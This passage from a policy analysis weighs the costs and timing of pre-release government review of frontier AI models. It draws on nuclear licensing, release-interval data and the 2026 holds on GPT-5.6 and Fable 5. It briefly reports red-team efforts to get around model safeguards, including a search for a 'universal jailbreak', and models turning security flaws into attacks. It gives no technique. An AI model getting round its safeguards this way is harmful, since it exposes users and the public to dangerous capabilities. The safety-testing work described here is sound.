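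*Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, attributes recent overruns to design choices and mismanagement as well as heavy regulation. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* divides responsibility among suppliers, subcontractors, the design and management team, and creditors. Because this method has no category for the regulator, it cannot isolate the regulator's share.

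Regulation probably caused a substantial minority of the growth in construction costs, and a larger share for plants that had to change their design partway through. Faster reviews would have prevented little of this increase, because it came from late changes to requirements and from how companies carried them out, both of which a regulator can cause even if it issues licences quickly.

### The same costs for an AI developer

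The closest AI equivalent to construction rework would be an order to retrain a model or add safeguards to it. Such an order would be most expensive if the rules changed after a large training run had begun. Safeguards could also raise the cost of every later use of the model. A developer would bear these costs even if the regulator decided in a day.

Fees would matter much less to a large developer than to a small one. A $57 million fee, the average for a design certification, would be about one day's revenue for a company that takes in $21 billion a year, but a full year's revenue for one that takes in $57 million.

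A model review could take far fewer than 179,395 hours. If ten reviewers worked on one model for three months, they would spend about 3,700 hours, based on the NRC's assumption of 1,481 productive hours a year per employee. That would cost $1.2 million at the NRC's 2026 rate. If each hour of review also created two hours of extra work for the developer, at the $250 an hour that NuScale's figures imply, that would add $1.9 million.

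The table applies this review to two imaginary developers, one a thousand times the size of the other. Each has spent a tenth of its annual revenue on a new model, which would increase its annual profit by as much as it spent. The table assumes that capital costs 10% a year and that all three months of the review are net delay.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20bn | $20m |
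| Fee | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| Extra paperwork | $1.9m | $1.9m |
| Cost of capital over three months | $50m | $0.05m |
| Profit missed over three months | $500m | $0.5m |

The large developer loses $550 million by waiting, nearly 180 times what it spends on fees and paperwork. For the small developer, fees and paperwork cost more than five times as much as the delay and take about 15% of a year's revenue. Under these assumptions, the delay costs as much as fees and paperwork for a developer with revenue of about $113 million.

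The result for the large developer is fairly robust. Even if the new model added only a tenth as much profit, waiting would still cost $100 million, not counting any customers who switch permanently to a competitor. The result for the small developer is less robust. A start-up with one product and a payroll of $1 million a month would spend another $3 million while it waited, about as much as the fee and paperwork combined.

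The NRC charges small companies lower fees, which leaves taxpayers to cover $10.4 million of its 2026 budget. An AI regulator could do the same. To try to shorten reviews, it could also ask large developers to pay for more reviewers. In this example, doubling the team for the full three months would cost another $1.2 million, while finishing a month earlier would save the large developer about $180 million.

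## How often frontier AI models are released

A review of a given length matters more to an AI developer when its next model is due sooner. OpenAI released new language models on at least 15 separate days between August 2025 and November 2026. Only seven of those releases had a higher overall benchmark score than any previous model, so the time between releases depends heavily on which models are counted.

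The table lists the main releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It leaves out most of the cheaper models, Claude Fable 5.1 and one of Google's four Gemini 4 models. The scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. "Record" marks a model that scored higher than every earlier one. If a model has a more powerful "Pro" version, the score is for that version.

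| Date | Company | Model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Aug 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.4 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0, record |
| 29 Sep 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3, record |
| 13 Nov 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 149.6 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1, record |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 |
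| 11 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 155.1, record |
| 5 Feb 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2, record |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 158.6, record |
| 16 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 161.7, record |
| 19 May 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 154.4 |
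| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5, record |
| 9 Jul 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (limited preview from 26 June) | 161.1 |
| 24 Jul 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 |
| 13 Aug 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 |
| 3 Sep 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (limited at first) | 169, record |
| 13 Oct 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | – |
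| 28 Oct 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon (selected users) | – |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174, record |
| 17 Nov 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | About 174 |
| 18 Nov 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | – |

The scores and most of the dates up to August 2026 come from Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index. The two GPT-5.6 dates are from OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and *Model Release Notes*. Argon's date is from Google's notes for developers, and Carbon's is from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the latest model in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives the scores for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, and a later Epoch article puts GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

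### Median release intervals

The next table covers August 2025 to mid-August 2026, a period in which every model on Epoch's list has a score. It counts models released on the same day as one release and leaves out the companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Company | Median interval, all named models | Median interval, models that beat the company's own best score |
|---|---|---|
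| OpenAI | 37 days | 56 days |
| Anthropic | 32 days | 56 days |
| Google | 54 days | 134 days |

Google's second figure is based on only two intervals, of 93 and 175 days. The true intervals between named models are probably a little shorter, because Epoch rates only models with at least four benchmark scores and so misses some minor variants.

The two medians differ mainly because companies release many models for reasons other than beating their best one, such as offering a cheaper or faster model. Between February and September 2026, Google released only Flash and Flash-Lite models, its less expensive lines, and none of them beat Gemini 3.1 Pro until August.

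Beating every other company's models is harder still. All six of the OpenAI models behind its 56-day figure did so, but Anthropic and Google each did it only once in that year. Across the three companies, at least ten models set a record from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, with a median gap of 49 days. Some of the margins were tiny, such as GPT-5 Pro's 0.3-point lead over GPT-5, which is well within the margin of error. If only gains of at least two points count, the median gap is about 76 days.

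OpenAI released models more often in the autumn of 2026. endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions, lists GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, all before GPT-6.2. Extending the count to 17 November cuts the median gap between all of OpenAI's named models from 37 days to 28. The median gap between models that beat its previous best score rises from 56 days to 61, although the improvements were larger than before.

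Google sped up too. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reported that Google planned to release models or updates almost monthly. A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场，7周内第四发，RSI时代真来了*, described Neon as the fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks. That is an average of about 16 days between releases.

### Which releases count as new models

A licensing rule would have to say which of these releases need approval, and the models' names are a poor guide.

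The clearest case is a base model trained from scratch. The developer first trains it on a vast body of text and other data, a stage called pre-training, and then improves it with further training. GPT-6 Astra seems to be one, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls it a new generation and credits large investments in pre-training and later stages.

A further-trained version, or update, starts from an existing base model, as Gemini 3.7 Flash probably does. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* says that the model's knowledge extends to March 2026 but in some subjects stops at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. The version numbers of GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 suggest that they are also updates, but OpenAI called GPT-5.6 a "next-generation model" despite its number. If a licence applied only above a certain amount of training computation, as in Salvador's scheme, and counted only the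 new training, it might not cover an update. That would be a serious gap if Fable 5.2 is an update, because it scored 11.5 points more than Fable 5.

Cheaper models are also hard to exempt from review. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, and said each could advance at its own pace. Terra, the middle one, scored slightly higher than the standard version of GPT-5.5, which had come out 11 weeks earlier. Luna costs a fifth as much as Sol and matched GPT-5.3 Codex, which held the record in February. Anthropic's Opus 5 was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A regulator that exempted cheaper models would soon be exempting capabilities it had reviewed a few months earlier.

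In a limited preview, the developer gives a model to chosen customers first. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days. GPT-6 Astra went first to organisations in an OpenAI access programme, with wider release to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Google offers early access to governments, healthcare providers and others through its *Fairwind Program*.

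Some previews never become general releases. OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the two models share a base model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable's restrictions and is available only to selected partners. A licence for the base model alone would not distinguish between them, even though the restrictions are much of what makes Fable 5 suitable for the public.

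Developers can also replace a model without the customer doing anything. On 8 October 2026, Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks after its release and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists a 1 December notice about automatic routing for Argon, seven weeks after its general release. A rule that covered only newly advertised products could miss this kind of change.

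### How much capability a month is worth

Release intervals don't show how much better each model is. The ECI gives a rough answer. The method, set out in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Many models have been scored on several of the same benchmarks, so Epoch can place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common. The scale draws on over three dozen benchmarks.

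The scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful, as Globaia points out. Epoch also recalculates the whole index when it adds models and tests. Fable 5 scored 161 in June 2026, according to ProPakistani, but 162.5 in the September data.

Epoch fitted a straight line to the 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year. The period began with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Earlier models had improved by about 6 points a year. At the newer rate:

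points gained in m months = 14 × m/12, or about 1.2 × m

Frontier models gain 3.5 points in three months, slightly more than the increase from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. In fourteen months, the review time for the Clinch River construction permit, they gain about 16 points, which is more than the 12.5-point gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5.

Progress has recently been faster than this. The line predicts a score of about 168 for early November 2026, but Fable 5.2 reached 174, near the top of Epoch's 90% prediction range and about five months ahead of the trend. The previous high was 169. From GPT-5.5 Pro in April to Fable 5.2 in November, the best score rose by 12.3 points in 200 days, a rate of 22 points a year. Such a short period is weak evidence of a lasting change, and the September and November scores may come from slightly different versions of the index. For now, the best score is probably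 rising by between 1.2 and 1.9 points a month.

The index is a poor measure of danger because it averages many skills. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.5 Pro, but the government held it back because of its abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026). A regulator that reviewed only models with record scores would not have reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol.

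### From the end of training to release

A regulator could review a model in the weeks between the end of training and the planned release without necessarily delaying the release, because the developer is usually testing the model then. Developers rarely announce when training ended, so most of the evidence on how long this period lasts is indirect.

Sam Altman said OpenAI had finished pre-training a model code-named Spud on 24 March 2026 and expected to release it within a few weeks. If Spud was GPT-5.5, as the timing suggests, it was released 30 days later. Google's Gemini 4 was still in pre-training when Alphabet reported its second-quarter results in July 2026, and Argon was generally available by 13 October. These periods include the training that follows pre-training, so the finished models existed for less time before release.

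A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the newest information in its training data. Training must have ended after that date, so the time from cutoff to release is an upper limit on the time between the end of training and release. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026 and came out on 24 July, 8 to 12 weeks later. For GPT-6 Astra, APIYI (2026), which sells access to the model, gives a cutoff of 30 April, about 18 weeks before release. OpenAI had slowed that release to add safety testing, after finding that the model might be able to discover and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems.

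A new flagship model probably takes one to three months to go from the end of pre-training to release, and safety testing takes up only part of that time. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and strengthening its safeguards. It used over 700,000 A100 chip-hours on automated attempts to get around those safeguards. Ten thousand A100s could do that in three days, so much of the time probably went on fixing problems and testing again. Outside experts also attacked the model by hand, and OpenAI planned for this to continue during the preview.

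A regulator that starts its review before release may not be testing the final model. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing tasks. OpenAI believed some of them had missed last-minute improvements, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). An early review would therefore need at least a short check of any later changes.

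## When a review delay makes approval obsolete and when it is only a handicap

A licence for an AI model could come too late in three ways. The model could be out of date by the time the regulator approves it. The regulator's tests could be out of date by the time it applies them. Or the developer could lose its customers to rivals that didn't have to wait, even if the model and the tests were still up to date.

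Obsolete approvals and commercial handicaps can occur separately. A regulator that decides in a week may still be using last year's tests, and an 18-month review may do a developer little commercial harm if all its competitors face the same wait. How quickly a regulator would have to work therefore depends on which problem it most needs to avoid.

### Parallel reviews, single reviews and replaced applications

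Suppose a developer finishes a new model every T months and the regulator takes L months to review each one. For now, assume the review starts when the model is otherwise ready for release, so the review delays release by the full L months.

If the regulator reviews the models in parallel, the developer still releases one every T months, but each comes out L months late. On average, L/T reviews are open at once.

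If the regulator reviews only one model at a time from each developer, and L is longer than T, the developer can release only one model every L months. It would presumably submit its newest model each time and skip the ones in between. With an 18-month review, the newest public model would be 18 months old at release and 36 months old when the next one arrived.

In the worst case, each new model replaces the one under review and the review starts over. If the review time L is longer than the time between releases T, the regulator never approves anything.

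The table shows how review time affects a developer that finishes a model every three months. The NRC planned 42 months for NuScale's first safety review, and the 2025 executive order gave the agency 18 months to decide on a reactor. The 30-day figure represents a review designed for AI. The lag is in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming the usual gain of 14 points a year.

| Review time | Reviews open at once | Lag, parallel reviews | Average lag, one review at a time | If each model replaces the last |
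|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 months | 14 | 49 points | 72 points | No approvals |
| 18 months | 6 | 21 points | 30 points | No approvals |
| 30 days | One third | 1.2 points | 1.2 points | Every model approved |

With parallel reviews, the lag depends on the review time and on how fast the best models improve, not on T. A developer that released twice as many models, each half as big an improvement, would double the regulator's workload but leave the public no further behind. Comparing an 18-month review with a release every few weeks is therefore more useful for estimating staffing needs than obsolescence. At the faster pace of mid-2026, about 22 points a year, the 18-month lag would grow to 33 points and the 30-day lag to 1.8.

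Suppose every developer had faced the same review since early 2023 and had still improved its models as fast as it actually did. By Epoch AI's scores and release dates, an 18-month review would have left OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, as the best approved model in early December 2026. It scored 147, compared with 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. With a 42-month review, the best would have been GPT-4, released in March 2023, which scored 126.

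Parallel reviews also need many reviewers. If three developers each finish a model every three months, and ten reviewers work on each model throughout, an 18-month review needs 180 reviewers, who would cost about $90 million a year at the NRC's hourly rate. A 30-day review needs ten reviewers, who would cost about $5 million a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has a budget of $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way. That budget would pay for about 30 reviewers at the same rate. A regulator that promised parallel reviews without the staff would end up doing them one at a time.

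A regulator could accidentally create a rule under which each new model replaces the last one in review if it required a new application whenever the developer changed the model. Release intervals vary, so some models would still get through. Between August 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI released seven models that beat its own previous best score. If each had entered review on its release date and dropped out when the next one arrived, a 30-day review would have approved six of them, a 60-day review four, and a 90-day review only GPT-5.5.

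An approved model is obsolete when it is released only if a better one is already available without approval. The better model could come from a rival outside the licensing system, or from the same developer if the rules exempt updates and an unreviewed version soon replaces the approved one. If everyone had faced an 18-month review, o3 would be the best model on the market, because every newer one would still be waiting. The public's models would be far behind the developers' latest, which is a serious drawback, but approval would still be worth having.

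### Review that overlaps with development

If the review overlaps with training or testing, the net delay is shorter than L:

net delay = the larger of (L − overlap) and the final check

The final check covers changes the developer makes after the main review. Suppose the regulator can use two months between the end of pre-training and the planned release, and needs a week for the final check:

| Review time | Net delay | Lag |
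|---|---|---|
| 42 months | 40 months | 47 points |
| 18 months | 16 months | 19 points |
| 3 months | 1 month | 1.2 points |
| 30 days | 1 week | 0.3 points |

Overlapping the review with development by two months removes most of the delay from a short review but has almost no effect on a long one. To avoid the delay from an 18-month review, the regulator would have to start before the developer had trained the model, when it could examine only plans and company procedures. Overlap also doesn't reduce the number of reviewers needed, which depends on the full review time.

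Some delay comes from fixing faults rather than from slow review. If a review finds a fault that takes the developer a month to fix, the release is delayed by that month however quickly the regulator works.

### Tests that go out of date

A test is useful to a regulator if it separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. As models improve, they all start to get nearly full marks, and the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI built its index partly because this kept happening to individual benchmarks.

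An example in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, gives a rough idea of the speed. On a test of reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture, scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If models gained the usual 14 points a year on the index over that time, the slope in Epoch's formula (the a in the previous section) comes to about 0.2. Now suppose a regulator chooses a test with the same slope on which the best current model scores 50%. The formula predicts these scores for the best model later on:

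| Age of the test | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 56% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 18 months | 98% |
| 42 months | Over 99% |

This is only one benchmark, and others will have different slopes. But if a regulator fixed its tests at the start of an 18-month review and used them on models submitted at the end, it could expect the tests to be nearly useless for ranking those models.

The tests might still be good for other purposes. If a test measures whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, a pass is alarming no matter how many models have passed. A more serious problem is that the regulator may not know what to test for. Carpenter (2024) doubts that approval regulation, the method in Salvador's scheme, fits frontier AI, partly because of "Knightian uncertainty", meaning that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the possible harms. The regulator then can't be sure which experiments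 to require. A longer review wouldn't necessarily help, because the extra months might go to the wrong tests.

Rules about which models to review can also go out of date. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. If so, the threshold would have started to miss highly capable models before the bill could take effect.

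A test's age at the time of the decision is the length of the review plus the time between the test's last revision and the start of the review, so a quick review isn't enough to keep tests current. If the regulator writes its tests into formal rules, the best models can gain eight or nine points during the seven or eight months of White House review and public comment. Even a one-day review would then use tests at least seven or eight months old. If the regulator published its tests as guidance instead, it could change them between applications.

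In a long review, the regulator also has to decide whether to change the tests partway through, as the NRC did with its requirements for the ESBWR and the AP1000. That decision would seldom come up in a 30-day review.

### Rivals that do not wait

The commercial effect of a review depends on how far ahead the developer was and on whether its rivals also have to wait:

lead at release = original lead − (developer's net delay − rival's net delay)

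If a developer and its competitor wait equally long for review, the developer's lead doesn't change. If only the developer waits, it stays ahead as long as review delays its release by less than its lead. A developer with a six-month lead would still be five months ahead after a one-month delay, but an 18-month delay would put it a year behind, or about 14 index points.

A delay shorter than the developer's lead still does some harm. In the one-month example, the developer loses a sixth of the time in which it has the best product, which is probably when it can charge the most.

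American developers have short leads over one another. Fable 5.2, for example, held the top score alone for only eight days. A licence that covered every American developer would not change their order, but a few weeks' difference between two reviews could. The government's hold on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a small example. Fable 5 had the top score on Code Arena, where users judge models' code without knowing which model wrote it. Once it was unavailable, the best-ranked model that people could use was the Chinese GLM-5.2, according to *The daily driver* (2026) in the newsletter China AI Dispatch.

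### The lead over Chinese and open-weight models

Chinese developers are the most likely to escape American licensing. The next table uses Epoch's scores to show how long each record-setting American model stayed ahead of every Chinese one.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match its score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 Apr 2026 | 8.0 months |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 Apr 2026 | 6.0 months |
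| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 Jul 2026 | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 Jul 2026 | 5.3 months |

The median lead is six months. Each score has a margin of error of two or three points, which could move a lead by a couple of months either way. Over a longer period, Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14.

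Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, in the first part of 2026. The four months measure how long ago closed models were at the level open models have now reached. A developer planning a release needs to know how long open models will take to reach its new level, and gaining eight points at the usual pace takes about seven months.

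The estimated lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), reports that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which K3's developer, Moonshot, published results. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He expected it to perform worse in practice than on benchmarks.

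Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote after K3's release that the U.S. lead had shrunk to a matter of weeks (quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). In October 2026, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, overtook GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index 50 days after Astra came out (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). By early December, though, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on that index (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could widen to nine months, partly because of American export controls.

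Six months seems a reasonable working figure for the lead. A 30-day net delay would then be a handicap, a three-month delay would use up half the lead, and a delay of more than six months would eliminate it. If the true lead is only 50 days, a 30-day delay leaves 20 days and a three-month delay eliminates the lead.

Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones, so they can win customers before they catch up. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 in one user ranking and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But some Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and Mowshowitz thinks K3 is partly a product of this. Delaying an American model would therefore also slow some of its rivals.

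A licence could apply to foreign companies as well as American ones. Sexton, for example, would require a review of any frontier model that a company wants to release in the United States. Companies selling to American businesses would then face the same delay, but the rule would not help American developers in other countries or stop people from downloading weights. The White House's voluntary reviews in 2026 were less even, covering certain closed models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

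### The dispute over approval before release

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order under which advanced AI would have to be "proven safe" before release. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, replied in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the danger was real but approval was the wrong answer. He points out that developers often need only months to build a model, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He expects delay and uncertainty to discourage experiments, and he thinks approval would burden American firms while determined criminals used open models from abroad.

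The aircraft comparison exaggerates the likely delay. Manufacturers design and test a new aircraft during much of those five to nine years, so the net delay is shorter. A model review also need not take as long. Sexton, who wants mandatory review, agrees that slowness is a weakness of government agencies and notes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. He proposes making decisions time-limited and reversible, and evaluating models continuously during development.

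Castro's argument about lost benefits is stronger. With parallel reviews, the public is always behind by the full net delay, in medicine and science as much as in anything dangerous. A 30-day delay is a small loss if the safety check is useful, but the check would have to prevent very serious harm to justify an 18-month delay.

His point about open models is weaker than it looks, because criminals would have to wait for those models to catch up with closed ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open models were about as good at hacking as closed ones released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch's October 2026 figure is six to seven months. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

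A review can lengthen or shorten that preparation time. Suppose open models will match a new closed model in six months. If the developer releases the closed model to everyone immediately, defenders have six months before criminals get an open equivalent, although criminals may find ways around the closed model's safeguards sooner. If a one-month review blocks all access, defenders have only five months. If the review lasts 18 months, criminals get the open equivalent a year before defenders get the closed model. But if hospitals, banks and software companies can use the model during a one-month review, they keep the full six months and are the only users for the first month.

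Review therefore gains time for defence only if defenders get early access, which Sexton also proposes. In October 2026 Epoch reported a case that shows why this time matters so much. An open model, GLM 5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

A licence that applied only to release would also let the developer use the model internally. With an 18-month review, the developer's staff would have models 21 points better than anything the public had, and could use them to build still better ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan think dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, which a release review would miss. The longer such a review takes, the more of the risk comes from models that no outsider has checked. Sexton's continuous evaluation would partly address this, as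 would the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill he describes. The bill would require licensed private auditors to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend a model even during development.

A fixed review delay does little to reduce the pressure on developers to race, because the first company to apply is still the first to get approval. At a cost of capital of 10% a year, an 18-month wait lowers the present value of winning by about 13%, which is hardly enough to make anyone slow down. A review that went faster for well-prepared applicants would have more effect. NuScale lengthened its review by applying before it had finished its tests, and an AI developer that expected a longer review for applying early would have a reason to finish its safety work first.

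Castro's other main fear is that a government with the power to approve models would use it to punish companies it disliked, and he mentions Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Slow reviews would strengthen this threat, because an official could do great damage without refusing a licence. In the earlier example of a developer with $20 billion in revenue, each month of delay cost about $180 million. A legal deadline would limit an official's power to do this by delaying. Sexton shares the worry about favouritism but draws the opposite conclusion, because the White House could already stop a release without any regular process. A company can plan around a 30-day review and overlap it with its own testing, but it can't plan around an order that arrives three days after launch, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

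## Two American models held back by the government in 2026

In June 2026 the US government held back two frontier models. It made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launch, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. The first hold lasted 18 days and the second 13. Neither followed settled rules, because the White House was still designing a procedure for reviewing such models.

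### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up a two-part review process. The first part is a classified set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The second is a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model they are working on is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early.

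The government's access lasts up to 30 days and ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The order sets no limit on the time between the two releases, so a model could spend 30 days with the government and several more weeks with partners before the public gets it.

The 30 days also limit access, and no decision is due when they end. The order expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, a developer could submit a model, hear that officials thought it dangerous, and release it anyway.

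An earlier, stricter draft would have required developers to submit models 90 days before release, according to Best AI Tools' *OpenAI agrees to let US government review AI models before release*. Critics including David Sacks and Elon Musk reportedly warned of a "chilling effect" on AI development. The White House pulled the draft on 21 May, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Both sources are secondary, so the draft may have been less strict than they suggest. The difference in length matters because a 90-day delay would use up half of a six-month lead over Chinese developers.

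The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that the review could be too short to identify the risks. It adds that developers may decline to take part, and that the order relies on existing budgets without saying clearly what resources the testing would need. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could afford only about 30 reviewers by the earlier estimate.

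CAISI also has voluntary agreements with developers, separate from the order. According to NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, these agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. CAISI did the testing in both June cases.

### The hold on GPT-5.6

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to the government about a month before launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. Sam Altman met White House officials in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect to need government approval for each customer.

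On 26 June OpenAI launched all three sizes of the model in a limited preview for about 20 companies, each approved by the government. In a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". CAISI then ran additional tests, and the Commerce Department approved a public launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. The department gave its approval on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day.

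If OpenAI was ready for an open launch on 26 June, all 13 days were net delay. OpenAI did continue its own testing during that time, and it used the preview to find out how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work. It could have learned much of that from a public launch too, but with more people exposed to any fault.

OpenAI complied, but wrote in its launch announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step and the surest way to a broad release within weeks, and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

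OpenAI objected to the restriction on access, not to the government testing its models. GPT-5.6 spent about a month with the government and then 13 days with selected partners before its general release, which is roughly the sequence the order describes. The order does not solve the access problem because it sets no limit on the partner stage, so a developer that fully complied with the finished framework could face the same restriction for longer.

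The hold also covered Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models. Luna only matched the overall capability of a model OpenAI had released in February, but an overall score would not have been a safe basis for exempting it. The government was mainly concerned about cybersecurity, and OpenAI reported strong gains for all three sizes on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks.

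### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack the model's safeguards in the weeks before the release. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

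Some officials were still unhappy. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

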